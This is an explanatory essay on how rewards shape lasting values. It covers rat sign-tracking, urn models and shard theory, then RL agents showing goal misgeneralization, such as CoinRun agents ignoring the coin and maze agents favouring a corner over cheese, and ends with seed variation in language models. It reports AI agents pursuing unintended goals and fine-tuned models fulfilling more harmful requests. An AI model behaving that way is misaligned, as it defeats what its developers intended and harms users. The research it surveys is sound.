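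Researchers have found leads but have not firmly identified any of the genes involved. King and colleagues found 14 stretches of DNA linked to the behaviors, including one on chromosome 1 that was linked to seven of their 12 measures. The link to a region on chromosome 18 is more credible because it also appeared in a separate group of rats tested in Michigan. Gileta and colleagues reported 46 associations. None would survive the strictest correction for the number of tests they ran, but they consider that correction too strict because their measures are closely related. One variant was associated with more sign-tracking in Harlan rats and less in Charles River rats. The variant probably has no effect itself and instead lies near different versions of the relevant gene in the two populations. Many genes seem to each have a small effect.

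### Dopamine receptors before the first trial

Genes and early life would have to act through the brain, and one recent experiment measured a difference there before training began. In *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025) gave male rats increasing doses of quinpirole, a drug that activates D2 dopamine receptors and makes rats move more. They classed the 23 rats that moved most on the drug as high responders and the other 24 as low responders. A week later, all the rats began the usual five days of lever training.

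High responders touched the lever more and scored higher on the tracking index, but the two groups visited the cup about equally often. Judging by the reported test statistic, the grouping accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in the index. Because the drug test came first, learning about the lever can't have caused the difference in sensitivity to the drug. Many studies compare the brains of sign-trackers and goal-trackers after training, so they can't rule out that learning caused the differences they find.

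It is less certain that the test measured receptor sensitivity. The researchers ranked the rats by their total movement on the drug, so a generally active rat would have counted as sensitive. The high responders also moved much more after a plain saline injection, and an active rat might bump into the lever more. But the high responders did not visit the cup more, and they did not move more than the others on cocaine.

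If sensitive receptors helped a rat learn to want the lever, the two groups should have started out alike and diverged over the five days. The researchers did not detect this divergence, though they may have had too few rats to see it.

They also tested D1 receptors in some of the rats. Those that responded strongly to both drugs had the highest tracking scores, but there were only six of them, and the D1 test came after the lever training and a dose of cocaine.

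The flexibility that Nasser and colleagues measured before lever training modestly predicted later sign-tracking, so some of the difference between rats exists before they first see the lever. Not every relevant difference is visible that early, since Flagel and colleagues' ordinary rats started out with similar dopamine responses to food. These studies don't show whether the early difference comes from genes or early life.

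### Mothers, cages and unreliable food

Early experience can affect how much a rat sign-tracks. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite one study in which rats separated early from their mothers tended to sign-track more as adults, and another in which rats raised in an enriched environment sign-tracked less than rats raised alone. Studies like these are better evidence about rearing than a comparison of suppliers, because the experimenters control how each pup is raised.

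The stress hormone corticosterone may be involved, since rats and mice that release more of it tend to sign-track more. Most laboratories keep all their rats in much the same conditions. King and colleagues housed theirs in pairs in identical cages, and the rats still ranged from sign-trackers to goal-trackers. Isolation or the loss of a mother can't explain that range, but smaller differences might, such as how much attention each pup got in the nest.

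Experience during training can also have lasting effects. Rats sign-track more when the lever predicts food only some of the time, which is surprising if a lever's attraction depends on how much food it predicts. In 2014, Robinson, Anselme and colleagues reported in *Initial uncertainty in Pavlovian reward prediction persistently elevates incentive salience* that rats that had started with uncertain rewards remained more attracted to the lever even after it had become a nearly perfect predictor of food. Heck and colleagues describe the same pattern across sequences of high, moderate and low uncertainty. Rats that started with high uncertainty responded more vigorously later, whatever they had experienced most recently.

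The simple update rule gets this wrong. If food follows the lever half the time, the lever's value hovers around 0.5. Once food follows every time, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the value to 0.96 within one 25-trial session. A rat that had reliable food from the start would have a value close to 1. The rule therefore predicts that the two rats will soon be almost indistinguishable, and that the one with the uncertain start will want the lever slightly less.

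This is the most direct evidence that sign-tracking is path dependent, because rats with the same current training behaved differently depending on what came earlier. Heck and colleagues think uncertainty makes the dopamine system more reactive, somewhat as repeated drug use does. They cite an experiment that fits this idea, in which pigeons trained with uncertain rewards pecked more and kept doing so when a new cue replaced the old one. The change therefore could not have been confined to the value of one cue.

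However, the experimenters created the uncertainty, and it was a large change from the standard procedure, in which a pellet follows every lever presentation for every rat. The experiment shows that early training can have a lasting effect, but not that something as small as which way a rat was facing on the third trial can have one. It also shows only that the effect lasted for the rest of the experiment, not that it lasts for life.

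### From the cup to the lever

A chance event early in training can have a permanent effect only if later training doesn't undo it, and rats do change their behavior. Most start out favoring the cup, where they have already collected pellets. If early habits always lasted, nearly all rats would be goal-trackers.

With alcohol as the reward, the change from goal-tracking to sign-tracking can take much longer. *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues* reports that lever contacts rose over 27 sessions as rats made this shift, so a laboratory that stopped after five sessions would have described them quite differently.

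Some of the apparent difference between individuals could therefore be a difference in speed. Two rats that end up behaving the same way will look like different types on day 5 if one gets there on day 3 and the other on day 10. Speed can't explain all of the difference for food, because the groups stayed distinct in Meyer and colleagues' longer training. The schedule also matters, because short gaps between trials can make even Cinotti and colleagues' "latent" sign-trackers go to the cup.

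### Animals with the same genes

To find out how much chance matters, researchers would ideally train genetically identical animals. Inbred strains, produced by mating brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations, come close. Fitzpatrick and colleagues mention that two inbred rat strains, Lewis and Fischer, differ in how much they sign-track, which again suggests that genes matter. To study chance, it is more useful to compare rats within one strain, because inherited differences can't explain much of the variation among them.

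Inbred animals do learn to approach cues. *Continuous cholinergic-dopaminergic updating in the nucleus accumbens underlies approaches to reward-predicting cues* describes 24 mice of the common inbred strain C57BL/6J, 12 of each sex, that learned to approach a touchscreen signal presented before strawberry milkshake. On average, the mice spent more and more time approaching the signal, but we can't tell from the average whether some approached it while others waited where the milkshake would arrive.

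Genetically identical animals can become different in other ways. In *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice* (2013), Freund and colleagues put 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure and tracked their movements. As the mice got older, they differed more in how much of the enclosure they covered. Those that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The mice had different experiences in the same enclosure, since each chose where to go and had to deal with 39 others. They may also have differed slightly before they went in. A rat alone in a chamber has fewer ways to shape its own experience, but it does choose between the lever and the cup.

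In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025), Liebana and colleagues followed mice for weeks as they learned a visual decision task. The mice went through different sequences of strategies, and a mouse's early strategy predicted the one it used weeks later. Path dependence would produce this pattern, but so could a lasting inborn difference that shaped both the early and late strategies.

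No experiment has yet separated chance from genes as causes of sign-tracking. The heritability studies show that genes have some influence, and the uncertainty experiment shows that early training can have a lasting effect. Neither shows how much two rats would differ if they had the same genes, rearing and sequence of levers and pellets.

### Drawing from an urn

A toy model illustrates how accidents alone could divide a population, though it leaves out most of what is known about rats.

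A hypothetical learner chooses where to go using a Pólya urn, which starts with one ball marked "lever" and one marked "cup". On each trial, the learner draws a ball at random, goes to the place marked on it and gets a pellet. It then puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. As in the real experiment, the pellet comes either way, but in this model it strengthens whatever the learner has just done.

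On the first trial, the chance of drawing "lever" is 1/2. If that happens, the urn then holds two lever balls and one cup ball, so the chance rises to 2/3. The chance of two lever visits in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Two cup visits are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Zero, one and two lever visits are thus equally likely after two trials, and likewise every total from 0 to 125 is equally likely after 125 trials.

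As the urn fills up, each new ball matters less and the share of lever balls settles down. It can settle anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A learner that starts with more balls is harder to sway. If it starts with $n$ of each kind and adds one at a time, the standard deviation of the final share is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n+1}}$$

which is about 0.29 for one ball of each kind and 0.11 for ten. The table counts a learner as a sign-tracker if it ends up choosing the lever at least three-quarters of the time, and as a goal-tracker if it chooses the cup that often. On a scale from −1 to +1, these are cut-offs of +0.5 and −0.5.

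| Balls of each kind at the start | Balls added after each reward | Sign-trackers | Goal-trackers | Intermediates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last row is close to the 35, 30 and 35 percent that Meyer and colleagues found in their rats, and it also has a peak at each end of the scale. This resemblance is not evidence that the urn model describes how rats learn, because the number of added balls is adjustable. But every learner in that row starts out identical, so a population can divide roughly into thirds without any inherited difference.

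Now consider learners that never change. Each one inherits its own probability $p$ of going to the lever, which can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, and keeps it for life. The chance that a learner picked at random goes to the lever on its first two trials is the average of $p^2$:

$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = \frac{1}{3}$$

The urn that starts with one ball of each kind and gains one per reward gives the same result, and the two models agree on every other sequence of visits too. Someone with a complete record of thousands of animals, each trained once, could not tell which model had produced it. A rat that prefers the lever on day 1 and still does on day 5 might have been born that way or have drawn a lever ball first.

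The models' predictions differ when an experimenter interferes. Suppose a cover blocks the cup until the food drops, so the first ten visits have to be to the lever. A learner that started with one ball of each kind now has eleven lever balls and one cup ball, so its expected long-run share of lever visits rises from 50 to 92 percent. For a learner that started with ten of each, it rises to 67 percent. Learners with a fixed $p$ go back to an average of 50 percent as soon as the cover comes off.

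Both genes and chance could shape real rats, with genes setting the mix of balls they start with. A learner that starts with ten lever balls and one cup ball has a 94 percent chance of becoming a sign-tracker, even though it still learns through the same random draws. The bred lines might start with a similar imbalance. Chance would matter most in animals that start with an even mix.

A good test of the path-dependent explanation would use rats of a single inbred strain, raised alike. Researchers would randomly assign them to a few early trials that favor the lever, a few that favor the cup, or ordinary trials, and then give them all several weeks of ordinary training. If the first two groups still behaved differently after that, early accidents could have lasting effects. Convergence within days would be strong evidence against the explanation.

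If inherited differences cause most of the usual split, the rats that had only ordinary trials should vary much less than genetically mixed rats raised and trained alongside them. The researchers would need several strains, because if every rat in a strain sign-tracked, their scores would vary little just because they were all near the top of the scale.

Even this would compare different animals, whereas researchers can retrain the same artificial learner with a new random seed.

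## Maze-running agents and the shard theory of learned values

Artificial agents are useful for testing ideas about how rewards become lasting motivations, because engineers can examine their internal workings and retrain them. One of these ideas is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 to explain where human values come from. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated in certain contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

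### A baby and a juice pouch

Pope and Turner's example is a baby who learns to want juice. At first the baby grabs at things more or less at random. When some juice reaches its tongue, inborn circuitry responds to the sugar with a reward, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing just then, such as reaching for a pouch in view. The baby is then more likely to reach for the next pouch it sees. Later rewards also strengthen the steps that lead up to reaching, such as working out where a pouch might be and moving around to find it. Together these tendencies become a juice shard, which pushes the baby's decisions toward juice when something suggests that juice is available.

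David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), explains why this process would produce many values at once. The inborn circuitry can't identify which thought or movement brought the juice, so it might crudely strengthen everything that became active in the last 30 seconds. This would also strengthen random twitches, but they would fade because they don't reliably lead to more reward. Whatever does would gain some influence, so the learner would end up with many partial stand-ins for reward.

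On this view, reward shapes a learner's values, but the learner need not value reward itself. Udell gives the example of people who avoid heroin because they know it would be intensely rewarding and could create a strong new value at the expense of their present ones. Shards also steer people toward situations that will strengthen those same shards, which makes the theory path-dependent. Udell admits that the theory doesn't explain well how people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, and says that it probably won't succeed.

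### A shard for the lever

Shard theory suggests why the rats differ, though this explanation is an inference from the theory. Suppose one rat is sniffing the lever when an early pellet drops and another has its nose in the cup. The pellet strengthens the first rat's tendency to approach the lever when it appears, and the second rat's tendency to go to the cup. Each rat then repeats what it did and gets another pellet while doing it, which strengthens the tendency further, much as drawing a ball in the urn model adds another of the same color. The first rat becomes a sign-tracker and the second a goal-tracker.

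This explanation accounts for intermediates, which would have both tendencies. It also explains why rats that got sick in their home cages kept gnawing the lever, since nothing had happened to weaken the tendency to approach it.

Other results are harder to explain this way. The pigeons that started under the omission rule never got grain on a trial when they pecked, so grain could not have strengthened the peck directly. It might have strengthened looking at the key, with pecking as the pigeon's inborn response to a small bright object that goes with grain, but that explanation depends largely on the inborn response. The salt-starved rats ran to a lever that had only ever come before something unpleasant, so no reward could have built a tendency to approach it. A shard for salt might have drawn on the rat's knowledge that the lever predicts salt, but this still leaves open how the rat knew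 that salt had become good.

The effects of early accidents also have to last. In Lesaint and colleagues' model, early differences between simulated rats eventually disappear. For shard theory to explain a permanent split, the stronger tendency has to keep the weaker one from catching up.

### Would a dog learn the same values?

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, an essay that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, argues that shard theory gives too much weight to experience and too little to brain structure. According to the essay, the theory predicts that the order of a learner's experiences can change its values a lot, while the structure of its brain need not matter much as long as the brain can form shards. But a dog that had the same experiences as a person would probably value quite different things, even though their brains share most of the same parts.

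Defenders of the theory reply that genes can shape values without encoding them directly. Genes determine which tastes, smells and sights count as rewards, and they can affect how quickly different parts of the brain learn. A dog and a child in the same house therefore get different reinforcement.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less informative about the rats. They all got the same pellets, but the bred lines still differed reliably. If inherited differences in learning determine which rats come to want the lever, then a record of a rat's experiences is not enough to predict its values.

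The essay also argues that shard theory neglects deliberate control. A person may reach for a juice box, remember that it belongs to a coworker and stop. Udell's version allows for this, because large shards can plan and keep smaller ones from activating, but Udell says little about when they will succeed. In the comments on *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, one participant accepts that the theory is right about very basic reinforcement-learning systems but wonders whether larger ones might develop higher-level goals. The agents in the experiments below are fairly basic, so the theory has a good chance of fitting them.

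### Two goals with the same training score

When an agent learns to do well in training, its engineers may not know which goal it has learned. A reward function $R$ gives a number for each step, based on the state $s$ the agent was in, the action $a$ it took and the state $s'$ that followed. Let $R$ be the reward the engineers intend, $R'$ some other reward function, and $D$ the set of all steps that can occur in training. Suppose that

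$$R(s,a,s') = R'(s,a,s') \ \text{ for every step in } D$$

and that the two differ on some steps outside $D$. Then for every policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and every training level $\theta$,

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) = V^{R'}(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the total reward the policy can expect. Training adjusts the policy using only these rewards, so it would run in exactly the same way if the engineers had intended $R'$. The training reward can't favor one goal over the other. Which one the agent ends up pursuing depends on what the network learns more easily and on chance.

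Goal misgeneralization occurs when such an agent remains competent in new situations but earns little of the intended reward because it acts as if it were pursuing $R'$. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioral objective.

Their definition also has to exclude agents that are confused. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following fixed rules with no goal. In a small grid world, the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent was 99.99 percent for one that led straight to the reward's old location and about 7 percent for one that wandered at random. The calculation is impractical in larger worlds, so researchers have to judge from behavior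 there.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

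An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 percent of the randomized levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent would hit the coin in passing, got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent may never have been pursuing the coin, even though its score alone could suggest that it did so in a little more than half the levels.

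Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the agent had learned different things. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is coming, and training improves the actor by comparing what happens with those estimates. The critic's estimates were high near the end wall, and having a coin in view made no significant difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic's estimates were highest just in front of it, but the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Neither part had learned to value the coin, and the places the critic valued most were not where the actor went to stay. This split differs from the one in Lesaint and colleagues' rats, because only the actor controls behavior once training is over. But it is another reason to doubt that a single stored value explains everything a learner does.

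The researchers got much better results when they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. In those levels, an agent that only went right sometimes missed the points, so "get the coin" and "go right" no longer always earned the same points. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original result and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to reach coins anywhere.

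### Cheese, gems and keys

In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it afterward, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. The mouse relied on the corner less when the cheese could appear in a larger region around it during training, but some reliance remained until that region was quite large.

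Another version tested color against shape. The researchers trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 tests, not counting mazes where the red line was in the way. This is a mistake only if the researchers wanted the mouse to seek lines, since nothing in its training indicated whether color or shape mattered.

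The third game comes closest to sign-tracking. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, which are the only source of reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons that showed how many it was carrying. Like the sign-tracker's lever, the key had regularly come before reward, and the agent pursued keys even when it had no use for them. However, the agent needed keys to get its reward in training, whereas the rat never needed to touch the lever.

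Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior in each experiment was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds. Unlike the rats, the agents all learned the same mistaken goal, with no division into coin-seekers and wall-seekers. The paper gives no run-by-run figures, so the runs may have differed in degree. But in these games, the structure of the task and the network seems to have mattered more than chance.

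### Inside one maze network

Turner later supervised a closer study of the maze agents, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It mostly examined one network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese somewhere in the five-by-five square at the top right. Mini's team placed the cheese elsewhere and looked at 5,239 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged.

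The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues tried to predict each outcome from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the two paths diverged
- the straight-line distance to the cheese from that same point

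The network was less likely to go for the cheese when these distances were greater. Together, the three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time, so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors.

The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would matter to an efficient planner, because the mouse can't walk through walls. The network seemed more drawn to cheese that looked close, as shard theory would predict for an influence activated by certain sights. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The same results could come from a single preference that weighs nearness to the cheese against nearness to the corner, and the behavior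 alone does not clearly distinguish between the two descriptions.

The researchers then looked inside the network, which processes a picture of the maze through many layers. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high numbers appeared at the cheese's location. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, the researchers replaced the numbers in them with those from a different maze. The swap changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place in both. The channels therefore influenced the choice mainly by recording where the cheese was, though they carried some other information too.

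When the researchers raised just one of the 256 numbers in channel 55, the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there. Altering all 11 channels worked slightly better. In mazes of one size, the average on a measure of how likely the mouse was to take each step toward a chosen square rose from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

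Mini and colleagues could also weaken the mouse's attraction to cheese without retraining the network. They recorded the network's internal activity with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted the difference while the mouse ran. The mouse then often behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. For the corner, adding a similar difference strengthened the attraction, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner difference at the same time produced both effects, so the two attractions were at least partly separate inside the network.

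These interventions are more direct than anything in the rat experiments, where a drug or a flash of light affects thousands of neurons with many functions. But they provide little evidence about whether training runs differ. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, each with a different size of cheese region, from one square to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues compared the behavior of 13 of them. All 13 were less likely to go for cheese that was more steps away or farther from the corner. The effect of how close the cheese looked was less consistent. It went in the expected direction in nine networks and the opposite direction in one, and it disappeared in three. The other two networks, trained with the smallest regions, did not seek cheese outside the five-by-five corner.

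These differences could come from the cheese region, the seed or both. The researchers also examined the channels of only one network. Their study doesn't show whether a second network with the same cheese region would have balanced cheese and corner the same way or tracked the cheese in similar channels.

### Training on the levels that go worst

Engineers can easily add levels that distinguish two goals when they know what the wrong goal might be. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that finds such levels automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one.

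Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose 1 percent of levels are distinguishing and each level's reward is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may leave the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

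Their alternative uses regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result on a level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A second program chooses training levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce its worst-case regret. If the mouse ignores cheese away from the corner, the program gives it more mazes with cheese placed elsewhere. A maze where the cheese can't be reached has no regret, so the program doesn't choose it. An agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum provably does almost as well as possible on any mix of these levels, however rare the distinguishing ones were in the original mix.

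In practice, the method helped but did not always work. The researchers tested it in three small worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in one and on a dish in another, and the third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing, and in the dish world until about 1 percent were. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. With the best version, agents learned the right goal in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

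That version relied on the researchers giving it the best possible score for each level. With an estimate instead, the method did worse than ordinary training in the key world, where the agent rarely did well enough by chance to show that a higher score was possible. The method also needs a way to find or create distinguishing levels, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

A small share of distinguishing levels, such as Langosco and colleagues' 2 percent, can be enough, but the thresholds show that the share needed depends on the task. The study's main results are averages over several seeds, so we can't tell from them whether every run learned the goal partly or whether some learned it fully and others not at all. This matters near a threshold, where the runs could all be intermediates or could be split as the rats were.

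### Over 100 training histories

Brown and Young (2026) examined how an agent's training history affects what it later seeks in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal throughout training, while others had a second stage with a different goal. The researchers trained 108 agents in mazes that contained only the goal, and 190 more in mazes that, during some stages, also contained a distracting object that gave no reward.

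They then put each agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and ran 100 episodes in each to see which object it reached first. Training had never required the agents to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object based on an agent's other choices, the scores predicted the agent's preference between two objects about 90 percent of the time, excluding near-ties.

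Shape attracted the agents more than color overall, but not in every case. An agent trained on a red cross later strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. Langosco and colleagues' mouse favored color over shape when it chose the yellow gem, although both groups used networks designed to process images. Whether an agent favors color or shape seems to depend on the particular objects and the training setup.

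Early goals also lasted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new feature.

Brown and Young note that this resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic model of Pavlovian learning in which all the cues present share one prediction error. A simplified version of their model shows how this sharing makes the order of training matter. Suppose an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, both of which start at 0. Each stage of training brings the goal's value to 1, and color and shape each gain half of whatever is missing. If the first goal is a red diamond, red and diamond both rise to 0.5. If the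 second goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Red and cross each gain half of the missing 0.5, so red rises to 0.75 and cross to only 0.25.

| Order of goals | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The same two goals leave the agent with different values depending on which came first. If the goals have nothing in common, such as a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 0.5 in either order. Likewise, reversing the stages could change the real agents' preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but the researchers saw no strong effect when the goals had no feature in common.

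But the effect of order was small in the collection of agents as a whole. Brown and Young compared several ways of predicting the agents' choices, using a standard measure of the gap between predicted and observed probabilities (lower is better).

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Training goals in their actual order | 0.151 |
| Training goals with their order ignored | 0.153 |
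| Only the last training goal | 0.204 |
| Every outcome treated as equally likely | 0.368 |

Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order barely changed them. Brown and Young conclude that the agents' values are path dependent. Their results support this in the sense that earlier training leaves traces and the order of training sometimes matters, but most of the variation depended on which goals an agent had been trained on.

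Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and no two agents had the same training history. They suggest that the many similar histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds, since chance effects in one run should average out over the others. That makes the average effects more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how much two runs with the same history would differ.

Their figures suggest a rough limit on how much chance affected the agents' preferences. When the researchers fitted the values of colors and shapes to each agent's own choices, instead of predicting them from its training, the error fell from 0.151 to 0.125. Differences between seeds could explain some of this gap, and flaws in the model could explain the rest. Predictions from training history could not have come so close if chance had thoroughly scrambled the agents' preferences. This is an inference from one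 kind of network in one kind of maze, and retraining even a few of the agents with new seeds would test it.

### Earning the reward and still getting it

These agents differ from the rats in two important ways. First, the agents' actions cause their reward. An agent that runs left in CoinRun gets nothing, and training soon removes the habit. Chance can lead to lasting differences only among behaviors that get about the same reward, such as seeking the coin and running right. A rat gets its pellet whatever it does, so the reward doesn't select against gnawing the lever or waiting at the cup. Rats may therefore diverge more easily, and the consistency of ten CoinRun agents is weak evidence about what ten identical rats would do.

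Because an agent's actions affect its rewards, a difference in goals between two seeds would also be harder to explain. Researchers would have to find out whether it came from the starting weights or from the different rewards that the agents' early actions had earned.

The second difference is that a sign-tracking rat still collects its food, at most a second or two late. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the reward it was trained to get, and that loss is part of the definition of goal misgeneralization. Ordinary sign-tracking does not meet the definition, because it appears during training and the animal loses almost nothing by it. The nearest match is the pigeons that learned to peck while pecking was harmless and were then moved to the omission rule. Like the agents, they kept doing what had gone with reward in the old situation, and they lost grain as a result. Unlike the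 agents, which had finished learning before their test, the pigeons could still learn from each loss, yet they went on pecking.

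## Language models trained the same way with different random seeds

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Developers may then train it to favor the better of two answers, often with a method called DPO. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets rewards for them. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

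### What a seed changes

In pretraining, the random seed sets all of the network's starting weights and the order of the text. Fine-tuning begins with weights the model has already learned, so the seed determines less. It sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights the developers add.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because training can only reward answers that the model happens to sample. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

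Suppose a model gives a certain good answer 10 percent of the time, and GRPO draws eight answers to a question. The chance that the good answer never appears is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. If it appears once and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the group's average reward is 0.125. The good answer's reward is 0.875 above that average, so the model will probably produce it more often in later samples. If it doesn't appear, all eight answers earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Two runs with the same questions and reward rule can therefore learn from different answers.

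A difference between two runs also has to be larger than the error in measuring it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, repeated one recipe with new seeds and reported that the variation between runs was about twice the error from testing on only 1,000 questions, which was 3.4 percentage points. Researchers who train each version of a model once can easily mistake a lucky seed for an improvement.

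### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known seed experiment used BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added layer.

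On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The copies also mostly made the same mistakes. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1 percent of the sentences, and all 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 sentences wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on these pairs, and from 4 to 76 percent on another type of sentence. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so a copy that scored 0 had taken the shortcut every time.

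The shortcut usually works on the training sentences, so training did little to discourage it. Similarly, the training rewards for the maze and CoinRun agents did not distinguish between two goals. But the agent learned the same wrong goal in all ten CoinRun runs, while the BERT copies learned the shortcut to very different degrees.

McCoy and colleagues also describe their own 2018 experiment, which more closely resembles the split in the rats. They trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of small network on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. In some kinds, every copy learned the same rule. In others, chance divided the copies, so that some strongly favored one rule and some the other.

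### Harmful requests and political opinions

More recent studies have looked at behavior that seems closer to values. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two sets of harmless questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination. They made 440 harmful requests to each model and counted how many it fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests fulfilled in every case. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion parameters fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

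Some of that gap probably comes from the test, because the models generated their words partly at random. If each answer independently had a 78 percent chance of complying, the highest and lowest of five scores would differ by about 5 points on average. The 9-point gap was also the widest the researchers found. But the seed had some effect, since scores also varied between seeds when the models always produced the most likely word.

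In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied political opinions. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and mixed the two sides' answers in the training data in 11 proportions. They put three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters through five sequences of training, each with three seeds. The agreement score is the number of answers matching the Democratic majority divided by the number matching either majority, so 0.5 means no leaning toward either party.

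The table gives the typical standard deviation of this score across the three seeds.

| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
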